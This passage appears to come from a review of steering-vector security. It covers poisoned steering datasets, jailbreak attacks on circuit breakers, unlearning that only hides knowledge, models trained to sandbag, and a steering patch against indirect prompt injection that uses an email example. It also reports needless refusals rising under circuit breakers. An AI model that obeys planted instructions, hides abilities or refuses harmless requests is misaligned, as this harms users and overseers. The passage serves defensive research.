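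These results depend on experiment more than on theory. Lee and Valiant proved their guarantee for independent samples from one distribution, with no adversary. Even then, the theorem requires about 28 billion samples at its least demanding settings. They did not try to reduce the constants, so the method may need far fewer in practice, but the proof does not cover 800 texts that an attacker has tampered with.

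The developer also has to guess what share of the training pairs is corrupted. Anderson and Phillips found that a simplified version of the estimator got noticeably worse on clean data as the guess rose, because the estimator discarded more good points. In most of their tests on corrupted data, they set the guess to the true share, which a developer wouldn't know. The steering experiments may have had the same advantage, since Anderson and colleagues report using the earlier paper's default settings when they compared estimators.

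### Why most other estimators changed little

Anderson and colleagues also tried several other robust estimators, and most gave nearly the same result as the ordinary mean. They suggest this is because an activation has more dimensions than the dataset has texts, and because activations don't follow the Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution that many of these methods assume.

The first reason is easiest to see with quantum entropy scoring, which looks for directions in which the data vary more than they should. Suppose every number in a clean activation varies independently with variance 1. With far more texts than dimensions, the variance is close to 1 in every direction, so a direction with a variance of 2 is suspicious. With few texts, chance alone produces directions of high variance. If d is the number of dimensions, the largest variance is around

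(1 + √(d/n))²

For 800 texts with 4,096 dimensions, this is about 10.6. The original method uses a threshold of about 1.7 when it expects 10% corruption, so it would treat clean data as corrupted and keep deleting points. Anderson and Phillips saw this happen on artificial data with 500 points in 500 dimensions, where the method's error was 20.8, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary mean. They raised the threshold to allow for chance variation, and the error dropped to 1.0.

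A high threshold also makes real corruption easier to miss, which may be why quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers in the steering data. The shortage of texts can't be the only cause, because the estimators did no better in the test with 8,068 pairs, which had more texts than dimensions. The shape of the data is a more likely cause, although both could contribute.

It's hard to predict which estimator will suit a dataset. On artificial Gaussian data, quantum entropy scoring was among the best methods, and a simplified Lee–Valiant estimator often did no better than the ordinary mean. Anderson and Phillips also tested language-model representations of the word "field", mixing sentences about farmland with sentences about areas of study, and both methods did well on that test. On steering data, only the Lee–Valiant estimator helped consistently. A developer who has a trusted dataset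 could deliberately corrupt a copy and see which estimator recovers the original vector.

### When the injected behaviour resembles the intended one

The Lee–Valiant estimator relies on bad texts lying far from the centre, but an attacker's pairs for a similar behaviour may lie close to it. Suppose seven good texts have the activations 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9, with a mean of 4, and an attacker adds three texts at 6. The ordinary mean rises to 4.6. The median of all ten is 5.5, and the three activations farthest from it are 0, 1 and 9, all from good texts. Discarding them and averaging the rest gives 5.1, so the patch leaves the estimate closer to the attacker's texts than the ordinary mean does.

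Something similar happened when power-seeking pairs replaced part of the wealth-seeking dataset in Llama. The vectors for the two behaviours have a cosine similarity of 0.77. The patched vector was closer to the power-seeking direction than the unpatched one was, because the estimator wrongly treated wealth-seeking texts as outliers.

The damage in such cases is usually limited because mixing two similar vectors produces a vector close to both, as the power-seeking row in the table shows. Injecting a similar behaviour sometimes improved the intended one. Despite failures like this, the patch usually reduced the influence of similar injected behaviours.

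Distance from the average can also fail to identify bad texts when the behaviours aren't similar. If each of an activation's 4,096 numbers varies by about 1, a typical good text lies √4096 = 64 from the average. A cluster of bad texts 64 away in one direction is therefore no farther out than the good texts, but it shifts the average by 6.4 if it makes up 10% of the data. Anderson and Phillips used clusters like this in their artificial tests, and the simplified Lee–Valiant estimator did poorly on some of them.

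An attack that replaces pairs is easy to notice. At 20% corruption, 160 of the 800 pairs are wrong, and anyone who reads a sample will see random characters or questions about an unrelated behaviour. Pairs for a similar behaviour are harder to spot, and the estimator is also least reliable against them. Robust averaging therefore seems more useful against accidental errors in large, automatically generated datasets than against a careful attacker.

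### Small edits in most of the texts

Nobody appears to have tested a robust mean on the synonym attack, but it would probably fail. Aidakhmetov and colleagues made about 120 edits per dataset, with at most five in any text, so the edits must touch at least 120/5 = 24 of the 40 texts. The robust mean treats the two sides separately, with 20 texts each, so at least one side has 12 or more edited texts and no clean majority.

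Robust estimators generally need more than half of the samples to be clean. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) explains that once half are corrupt, an adversary can make the data look as if they came from a different distribution of the same type. *Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions* (2025) states that no single estimate can have a worst-case guarantee when more than half are corrupt.

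This argument alone doesn't settle the question, because those limits assume the corrupted points can move anywhere, while synonyms move each text only slightly. Small shifts limit the damage, but they also create no outliers for the estimator to remove. If a supplier lowers all ten activations in the Lee–Valiant example by 0.5, the procedure discards the same two texts as before, and both its estimate and the ordinary mean drop by 0.5.

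Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, analysed this situation in general. They let an adversary shift every data point by a limited amount ε, measured as a root-mean-square distance, and asked which estimator has the smallest worst-case error. The answer is the ordinary mean. When the adversary can coordinate the shifts, the worst-case expected squared error is

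(ε + σ√(d/n))²

where σ² is the average variance per dimension. More texts shrink only the second term. The theorem assumes independent clean samples and covers the worst case, so a robust mean might still help against a particular set of edits. It could also do harm on such a small dataset. With 20 texts per side, the Lee–Valiant procedure would compute its rough centre from ten texts and correct it with ten at most, which would add random error.

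Researchers could easily test this inference by recomputing the poisoned vectors with a robust mean and measuring the attack success rate again. If the inference is right, the rate should stay well above the clean level. Refusal projection did much better against this attack because it uses the attacker's target direction, which no averaging method uses.

A dataset can lack a clean majority even without an attacker. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes an experiment on ten steering concepts in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. The score of a vector based on simple averages fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and its cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849. A robust mean would probably make this worse by discarding the few examples on other topics. Projecting out the topic direction raised the score to 0.583 but required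 topic labels. The paper's own method, which filters out unrelated variation using only the concept labels, scored 0.543.

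## Tampering with activations, and training models to notice it

The patches so far assume that whoever runs the model wants them to work. An attacker who controls the weights or the serving software can add another steering vector. If the developer steers with a patched vector w and the attacker adds u at strength β, the activation becomes h + αw + βu, and cleaning w does nothing to limit u.

*Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2024; first posted in 2023) described an attacker who adds harmful steering vectors to an open model and then distributes the compromised model as a web service or a download. *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues, December 2026) showed that anyone who can download an open model can turn it into a capable harmful agent. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, steering lowered refusal rates in four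 model families from 29–85% to 0–3%. The models largely kept their general knowledge and tool-calling accuracy, and GPT-OSS-120B's completion rate on the harmful tasks reached 73%.

Such results are weak evidence of what someone could achieve with prompts alone. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that, under idealised assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces the same activations as steering does. Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so they reach only isolated points in the space of possible activations, and adding a steering vector almost surely moves the activations off those points. An attacker could choose a vector that makes the activation at one token match another prompt's, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next token.

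The theorem only concerns exactly matching activations, though, and a prompt may well produce the same harmful answer through different ones. The theorem supports Mishra and colleagues' advice to test steering and prompting separately, but it doesn't show that a model is safe from prompts.

Wang and Shu suggested two defences against tampering but tested neither. Operators could check that a deployed model contains no added files, or developers could design the model to produce meaningless text when a vector is added.

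### Checking a server that may be compromised

The first suggestion can work when the attacker has broken into someone else's server. In attestation, special hardware hashes the server software at launch and signs the hash, and a client compares it with the hash of the software that should be running. *Attestable Audit* (2026) extends this to secret weights on an open-source server. The server hashes the weights it has loaded and adds that hash to the signed evidence. The client can trust the hash after checking the code that computed it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also ties each answer to the weight hash and the system prompt.

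Editing the weights to remove refusals would change the weight hash, and adding steering code would change the software hash. But a server may already contain steering code for legitimate reasons. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM, a widely used serving program, that takes the vector, layer and strength from its configuration and lets individual requests override them. An intruder could use these settings to steer the model without changing either hash. To catch this, a check would also have to cover the configuration and any steering options in each request.

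Other methods check what the server produced. In *DiFR* (2025), a verifier repeats a request on a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed, so nearly all the tokens should match the server's. With 300 tokens, this almost perfectly detected a provider that had stored the weights at 4-bit precision to save money. It should also detect steering strong enough to change an answer, but the published figures don't cover steering. Spot checks would probably miss an intruder who steers only certain requests.

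A verifier can also compare fingerprints of the activations. *TensorCommitments* (2026) warns that fingerprints from the last layer can miss tampering in early layers, so it checks selected layers instead, which adds under 1% overhead for the provider. Fingerprints that a verifier checks by replaying the text have a more basic problem. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a dishonest provider can write the text by any means and compute matching fingerprints afterwards. The check then proves only that the genuine model can process the text, not that it wrote it.

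Cryptographic proofs of the whole computation avoid this problem but are slow. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, one system handles models of up to 13 billion parameters and takes up to 15 minutes per proof. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove what a commercial service ran without revealing its weights.

These methods need the provider's cooperation. The survey found only one defence of this kind that customers can run alone, a statistical test that compares the service's answers with answers from reference weights. It detected various distortions with a median probability of 77.4%. For a closed model, customers have no reference weights and can only check whether the service's answers have changed over time.

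None of this stops someone running downloaded weights at home from tampering with activations, because that person chooses the software and doesn't have to prove to anyone that it is genuine. Many people want a model without refusals. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the refusal direction. Any of these models could also carry a backdoor. Developers can still decide what to release, or try Wang and Shu's second suggestion and change the model itself before releasing it.

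### Training a model to report steering

A model that could detect steering might report it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude models that someone might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then added concept vectors and asked whether they noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the vector was added at the right layer and strength. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar ability in an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Latent Introspection*. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms in open models, and traces the ability to preference training after pretraining.

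Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, tried to make detection reliable through fine-tuning. They computed a vector for each of 500 concepts, such as "apple" and "courage", by subtracting the average activation on 152 neutral words from the activation on a request about the concept. During training, they added a vector at the last token of a prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and asked the model a question such as "Do you detect any injected thoughts?" The correct answer reported the injection and named the concept.

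Half of the detection examples were straightforward cases like this. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. One eighth contained a random vector and one eighth contained no vector, and the correct answer for both was that there was no injected thought. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary tasks from Alpaca to preserve the model's other abilities. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of weight changes that a developer can switch on or off, and left the original weights unchanged.

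They then tested seven models on 121 new concepts:

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Concept named correctly after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
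| Llama-3-8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

No model gave a false alarm in the 125 trials on prompts without a vector, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 2%. Even a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms a day on a service with a million daily requests. In a smaller test on Gemma that varied which token received the vector, the false-alarm rate was 4 to 6%.

Detection also depends on the strength of the steering. Gemma detected nothing at strength 0.5, 56% of the vectors at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. Rivera and Africa explain this sharp rise with a standard result from signal detection. Suppose the numbers in an activation vary independently from prompt to prompt, following bell curves with standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The best detector for a known vector v then has a signal-to-noise ratio of

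α √((v₁/σ₁)² + (v₂/σ₂)² + …)

If σ₁ = 2 and σ₂ = 0.5, the vector (2, 0) has a ratio of α and the vector (0, 2) has a ratio of 4α. The vectors are equally long, but the second is four times as visible because it changes a number that normally varies little. Once the ratio passes the detector's threshold, detection rises quickly.

### Vectors the detector misses

Rivera and Africa also computed concept vectors by methods that the training hadn't used, and scaled them all to the same length. Detection depended closely on how similar their directions were to those of difference-of-means vectors:

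| Method | Cosine with difference-of-means vector | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.00 | 89% |
| Geometric median | 0.94 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

They place the cut-off at a cosine of about 0.6, but none of their methods gave a value between 0.29 and 0.70, so the cut-off could be anywhere in that range. They conclude that the model learned to recognise certain directions and doesn't respond to unusual activations in general.

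This is partly because training rewarded the model for reporting no injection when the vector was random. That makes sense for a study of whether models can recognise concepts, but it's a poor choice for a security alarm, because the detector learned to ignore vectors that an attacker could use. Korznikov and colleagues got harmful answers from several models by steering in random directions.

Rivera and Africa didn't report how often their models noticed a vector meant to weaken refusals, either. The detection tests used concepts such as "violin" and "justice". A separate test used a compliance vector but counted only harmful answers.

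### Noticing steering without resisting it

In that separate test, detection training had a serious side effect. It made Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers' best detector, more likely to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the model complied with 1% of 100 harmful requests before the training and 23% after it. With the compliance vector at the second-highest strength tested, compliance was 13% before the training and 49% after it. At the highest strength, it was 19% before and 55% after.

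Most of the 36-point gap at the highest strength was therefore present without steering. Steering added 18 points before the training and 32 after it. The trained model may be easier to steer, or the training may have moved more requests close to the threshold for refusal, where the same steering lets more of them through. The exact figures are uncertain because a program classified the answers by matching patterns in the text.

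Rivera and Africa offer two explanations. The first is that the computation that detects a vector doesn't counteract it. In Gemma, the shifts caused by different concept vectors turned towards a shared direction as they passed through the layers. Their average cosine with that direction rose from about 0.2 where the vector entered to 0.75 at the last layer. Adding the predicted final shift directly at the last layer made Gemma report a detection with a probability of about 0.50, as ordinary steering did, while adding the original vector there gave only 0.33. The shared direction produces the words "I detect an injected thought", but nothing in this process subtracts the vector from the activations.

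The second explanation is that fine-tuning itself damaged the model's refusals, as earlier studies had found even with harmless training data. This explains the 23% better, since no vector was applied in that case. The Alpaca examples may have contributed, although they were included to preserve ordinary behaviour. Training a second adapter on Alpaca alone would show how much of the damage comes from learning to detect steering.

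The training also reduced other abilities, though less in the Qwen models than in Gemma. Gemma's score on MMLU fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the adapter at 70% strength raised these scores to 67.0% and 66.5%, but detection dropped from 95% to 77%.

The researchers steered five models towards specific wrong answers to factual questions. After detection training, all five gave those answers more often, by between 4 points (Qwen2.5-7B) and 25 points (Gemma). One reason is that the untrained models often produced nonsense under strong steering. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen2.5-32B's answers were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer instead. This is the opposite of what Wang and Shu had hoped for, which was a model that breaks down when someone adds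 a vector.

This training makes the model less safe for everyone in order to detect a fairly rare attack. After it, a user who could only send prompts would have found Qwen2.5-32B far more willing to answer harmful requests, even without steering. The operator may also never learn that the model is being steered. The model was trained to report steering when asked, so the operator would have to keep asking, and an intruder who controls the server could remove the vector during the test, edit the reply or switch off the adapter. Detection doesn't help when someone steers a model they downloaded, because that person already knows about the vector.

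Rivera and Africa suggest training models to answer correctly despite an added vector, but leave open whether a model can learn this and still detect steering well. Building in control earlier may not prevent tampering. *Steerable by Design* (2026) trained models to respond to steering from pretraining onwards, but an attacker with access to the activations could weaken that control about as much as they could weaken ordinary steering.

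### Monitors that don't change the answers

An operator could avoid the side effect by keeping the detector separate from the model that answers users. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) trained monitors that use an adapter only for the monitoring question. These monitors could tell whether someone had added a fixed random vector to Qwen3-14B's activations or subtracted it. Rivera and Africa's models missed random vectors, so the difference probably comes from what each detector learned to report.

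*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cautions that fine-tuning may teach a model a mechanism for one task without revealing general self-knowledge. This matters for security monitoring mainly because such a mechanism may fail on steering vectors unlike those used in training.

Simpler monitors have the same weakness. *SteeringFrames* (2026) tested probes on a vision-language model steered by altered images. A probe measures an activation's component along a chosen direction. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, probes using the attacker's target direction detected the steering on 91 to 100% of prompts, while probes using random directions typically detected it on 6 to 49%, depending on the attack. An operator can monitor known directions this way, but an attacker with access to the model can choose others.

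Steering can also disable a monitor that detects harmful requests. Without steering, a probe on the refusal direction ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 99% of the time. When an image steered the model towards compliance, the figure fell to 55%, barely better than chance.

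## Circuit breakers: a defence built on internal representations

Unlike a monitor, which can flag suspicious activations, circuit breakers change the model itself. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a model so that its activations turn away from their usual direction when it processes harmful text. A harmful answer then tends to break down into nonsense or a refusal before it is finished.

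Ordinary safety training mainly shapes the first words of an answer, while circuit breakers act on the computation that produces the rest. In principle, it therefore shouldn't matter which jailbreak got the answer started.

### Two loss terms

Zou and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the original model and trained a second copy through a LoRA adapter. Training tries to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and their loss has two terms. If h is the frozen model's activation on a text and g is the trained model's activation at the same place, the terms are

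rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, g)), on harmful texts

retain loss = |h − g|, on texts where the model should behave as before

The rerouting loss is 1 when the activation still points in its original direction and 0 when it has turned by a right angle. Because of the max, turning it further does not lower the loss any further. The retain loss is the distance between the two activations, so it penalises any change in direction or length.

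Suppose the original activation on a harmful text is (3, 4). If the trained model produces (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 and the loss is 0.96. If it produces (8, −6), the cosine and the loss are both 0, even though the activation is twice as long as the original. In the trained models, activations on harmful text often became much longer. On a harmless text, a move from (1, 2) to (1.3, 2.4) gives a loss of 0.5.

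At step t of T, the total loss is

c(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + c(t/2T) × retain loss

where c is a constant. Almost all the weight is on rerouting at first, and by the last step the two terms count equally. Training took about 20 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

The choice of training texts matters as much as the formula. Llama-3 refuses most harmful requests, so those requests usually produce the activations that lead to a refusal. To get the activations that lead to a harmful answer, the researchers removed the requests from some examples and kept the answers. They also included refusals in the texts used to preserve the model's behaviour, so that it would still refuse harmful requests after training.

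The method was developed from RMU, a technique for unlearning, or training a model to forget something. RMU pushes activations towards one fixed random direction. Zou and colleagues found that this version failed to converge in their tests, and they got better results by requiring only that activations move away from their original direction.

### How this differs from adding a vector

Ordinary steering adds the same αv to every activation. A circuit breaker's trained weights shift activations differently for each text, and the retain loss keeps that shift small on harmless text. This is closer to conditional steering, except that training builds both the check and the response into the weights, so the operator has no threshold or strength to set and an intruder has no steering code to switch off.

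The protection also remains when someone copies the weights. This helps only if the unprotected version is unavailable, and anyone who wants harmful answers from Llama-3 can download the original.

### The original results

The first tests ran HarmBench requests under ten conditions, one without an attack and nine with an attack. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for some of these conditions. In prefilling, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. The steering attack added vectors computed from pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

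| Attack | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Automated rewording (PAIR) | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Optimised character strings (GCG) | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Steering | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
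| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Circuit breakers hardly changed general ability. Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following, fell from 8.05 to 8.00. Another version of Mistral, trained directly against GCG, resisted that attack slightly better (GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time), but its average attack success rate over all ten conditions was 31.7%, and its MT-Bench score fell from 7.60 to 6.00.

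Steering was the most effective attack on the ordinary Llama-3 but largely failed on the protected one. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) found something similar in models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A fixed change to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden ability in an ordinary locked model, but none of it in a model with rerouting. This is probably because rerouting acts on every pass through the model, so later layers disrupt the activations again after the change.

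Still, Zou and colleagues report their steering attack at only one strength per model. The damage from a steering vector can rise steeply with strength, so a stronger attack might achieve more than 8.7%.

Another defence, tested alongside rerouting, leaves the model unchanged and stops the answer whenever a probe flags a token as harmful. The threshold was set so that the probes caused about as many needless refusals as rerouting. On Llama-3, the average attack success rate over five conditions was 6.8% with the better of two probes, compared with 3.1% with rerouting. The probes faced an easier test, because the attacker didn't know about them.

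### Re-tests by other researchers

Schwinn and Geisler (2024) later ran a stronger version of the attack on input embeddings in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. An input embedding is the vector that represents a token before the first layer. An attacker with access to the model's weights can set this vector to any values, including ones that match no token in the vocabulary and so can't be produced by typing a prompt.

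The attack success rate was 100% on both protected models, partly because Schwinn and Geisler had begun counting an attack as successful if any of 20 answers to a request was harmful. Before that change, the stronger attack reached 51.7% on Llama-3 and 57.2% on Mistral. These figures are more comparable to the original 9.6% and 15.7%, and they are still several times higher. The 100% is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve, since someone with the weights can keep trying.

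The same attack succeeded 100% of the time on three chat models without circuit breakers. The defence therefore gave no lasting protection against this attacker, though it had not made the models more vulnerable.

A second re-test was much more favourable to circuit breakers. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write nonsensical strings that jailbreak Llama-2-7B when appended to a request. With 200 strings per request, the attack succeeded on 95 of 100 test requests against the ordinary model, and on none after the researchers added circuit breakers using the public training scripts. They then tested the model with circuit breakers on all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a larger set, and the attack succeeded on 10.

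In total, 65 strings worked on those ten requests. The string-writing model invented 43 of them, and the other 22 were already in its training data, which came from attacks on the unprotected model. Kumar and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers recognise harmful activations only if they resemble those from training. Consistent with this, Zou and colleagues found that when they trained circuit breakers on one category of harm at a time, protection against other categories depended largely on how similar those were to the training texts.

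### Why a failed attack proves little

The two re-tests gave ASRs of 1.9% and 100%, and both can be correct. An ASR measures one attack on one defence, so it sets only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. A better attack may break requests that this one didn't. Kumar and colleagues' strings were designed for the unprotected model, so their low success rate shows that circuit breakers stop many existing attacks, but not how often strings designed against the defence would succeed.

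In the original results, the embedding attack on the protected Mistral had an ASR of 15.7%, lower than PAIR's 23.3%. PAIR can only write text, and every text is also a sequence of embeddings, so an attacker who can choose any embeddings should in principle do at least as well. The most likely explanation is that the embedding attack didn't find the best option available to it, which was already a warning that its ASR could understate the model's vulnerability.

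Schwinn and Geisler recommend using embedding attacks as a check because, in other fields, attacks that could change a model's inputs without limit have reached 100% success. A much lower figure therefore suggests a problem with the test. They accept that such an attacker is unrealistic for closed models and matters mainly for open ones.

Researchers working on image recognition had learned this lesson earlier. They repeatedly proposed defences against adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, and others then broke them. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, even though their inventors had tested them with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the specific defence. To test a defence properly, an attacker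 has to work out what it relies on and try hard to defeat it, which is hard to expect from people who hope their own defence will hold.

The same thing happened with JBShield, the detect-then-steer defence with a reported ASR of 0%. That figure came from an evaluation its inventors called adaptive, but Derya and Sunar note that the paper didn't describe the attack's objective in detail and that no code was public, so others couldn't tell how strong the attack was. In Derya and Sunar's own experiments, a standard attack also failed to evade the detector, and only attacks designed to evade it succeeded.

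*JPU* (2026), a later defence that combines protection against jailbreaks with unlearning, comes with a dataset of about 70,000 jailbreaks from six existing attack methods. The dataset makes it easier to compare defences, but despite its size it can't test them against attacks adapted to each defence, because its prompts are fixed.

### Which attackers circuit breakers still slow down

Circuit breakers still offer some protection against attacks by users who can only send prompts, but less than the 2024 results suggested. Xiong and colleagues tested a Llama-3-8B model with circuit breakers against CoP, the newer automated attack they had used to measure the side effects of steering for helpfulness.

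| Llama-3-8B | ASR, requests as written | ASR under CoP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 71% |
| Ordinary, compliance vector | 38.5% | 81.25% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 52% |
| Circuit breakers, compliance vector | 2% | 70% |

The figures for the ordinary model come from 400 requests and those for the protected model from only 50, so the comparison is rough. Even without steering, CoP succeeded on about half of the requests to the protected model. Circuit breakers cut PAIR's success rate on Llama-3 by 60% in the original tests, but they cut CoP's by only about 25%.

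Compliance steering then raised the ASR under CoP from 52% to 70%, or from 26 requests to 35. The size of the effect is uncertain because the difference is only nine requests. If the measured rates are accurate, steering removed almost all the protection that circuit breakers provided, since the ordinary model's ASR without steering was 71%.

However, the circuit breakers held up very well on requests as written. The compliance vector led to only one harmful answer in 50, a far smaller effect than on the ordinary model. The vector may suppress the refusal while the rerouting still disrupts the harmful answer that follows. CoP disguises its requests, which may keep the activations from resembling those that trigger the rerouting. Testing only plain requests would therefore make the combination look almost perfectly safe.

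Circuit breakers can also limit harmful actions by agents. Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3 on 100 requests for harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email, and gave it the software function needed to carry out each one. Circuit breakers reduced the share of requests it complied with from 58% to 8%, and from 82% to 14% when the researchers forced the model to begin its answer with a function call. The harmful requests came from the user, so these results don't show whether circuit breakers stop an agent from obeying instructions planted in a web page.

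An attacker who has the model's weights can get past circuit breakers with the embedding attack. A fixed steering vector works less well, at least at the strengths tested so far.

### The cost in refused requests

To measure needless refusals, Zou and colleagues used 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They searched the answers for refusal phrases and, for the models with circuit breakers, also counted garbled text as a refusal. With circuit breakers, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3. The Mistral model trained against GCG refused 10.6% of the requests, and Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%.

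Llama-3 thus failed to answer about 20 more harmless requests out of 500. At the same rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would fail to answer 40,000 more of them. That may be acceptable for a model that handles dangerous subjects, but it is a serious drawback for a recipe assistant. Kumar and colleagues judge that defences of this kind often reduce usefulness too much to be practical.

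The WildChat test is also a weak measure of how the model handles harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because it mostly measures the effect on everyday use. Conditional steering appeared to do little harm on a general benchmark, but it refused many such requests. Zou and colleagues included requests of this kind in the texts to preserve, which should help.

### Hidden or removed

Zou and colleagues said they aimed to remove a model's ability to produce harmful outputs. The embedding attack shows that the ability was still there. Recent research on unlearning, the field that circuit breakers came from, has similarly concluded that hazardous knowledge remains in models after unlearning.

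In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, some models scored close to 25% on four-option questions, no better than guessing. The researchers then removed the option letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the answers themselves. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

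Some unlearning methods let the model work out the answer and then suppressed it near the output. Others, including those that looked most successful on the usual test, installed something like a backdoor that disrupts the model's computation when the text is about cybersecurity. The rerouting loss trains a model to do something very similar, but the finding is about unlearning and doesn't show that every circuit breaker works this way.

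For two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, the disruption moved the activations in a shared direction. When the researchers removed that direction, the right answer ranked first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%. Fixed changes to the activations had failed against rerouting in the password experiment. The difference may arise because the rerouting loss doesn't require all harmful texts to move the same way, which would leave no single direction to remove.

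Hiding knowledge can still be useful, because a user who can't bring it out gets no harmful answer, but the developer has to keep testing whether someone else can. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which models seemed to have forgotten specific information on standard tests, but could still be made to recall it with changed questions and strategic prompts. In a stricter test in 2024, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, then asked about other facts that couldn't be inferred from them. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

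## Steering vectors used as patches against prompt injection and backdoors

Circuit breakers and unlearning require further training, while a steering vector is a lighter patch that leaves the model's weights unchanged. In 2026, two projects tried steering vectors against attacks other than ordinary jailbreaks. One targeted prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in text an agent reads. The other targeted backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger.

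### Instructions hidden in an email

In an indirect prompt injection, an agent obeys instructions hidden in text that it retrieves, such as an email or a web page. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's emails, and one of them contains an instruction to send a message to a stranger. If the agent treats that instruction as the user's, it will send the message.

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tested a steering vector meant to prevent prompt injection. The hypothesis is that a model represents text it will follow as instructions differently from text it only reads, and that the difference lies roughly along one direction in its activations. Subtracting that direction from the activations on retrieved text should let the model use the information in an email without following instructions in it.

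The tests covered two kinds of attack. In a tool hijack, the injected text makes the agent use a tool the attacker chose, as in the email example. In parameter manipulation, the agent uses the right tool but with a value the attacker chose, such as a different recipient.

### The five-step recipe

Russinovich computes a separate vector for each model:

1. Collect paired episodes that differ in only one respect, such as how much authority the injected instruction claims or whether the user has told the agent to follow the retrieved text. Record the activations on the injected text and whether the model obeyed.
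2. Subtract the average activation on injections that the model resisted from the average on injections that it followed.
3. Check that separate parts of the data give similar directions, and that the direction still tells followed from resisted injections at a level of claimed authority left out of the fit.
4. Test the direction on new episodes. Subtracting it must make the model follow fewer injections, and adding it must make the model follow more.
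5. Recompute the direction from the full set of samples, choose the layers and strength, and subtract it from every token of tool output.

Steps 4 and 5 include a capability test so that a vector can't pass just by stopping the model from acting. If the unsteered model sometimes took no action on tasks without an attack, the steered model must not do so more often.

The fourth step matters because a direction can predict behaviour without controlling it. One candidate direction separated attacks cleanly in new data, but steering along it left the attack success rate at about 30%. Adding the final direction for Llama-3.1-8B raised the rate from 13.5% to 55.8%, so that direction affects whether the model obeys.

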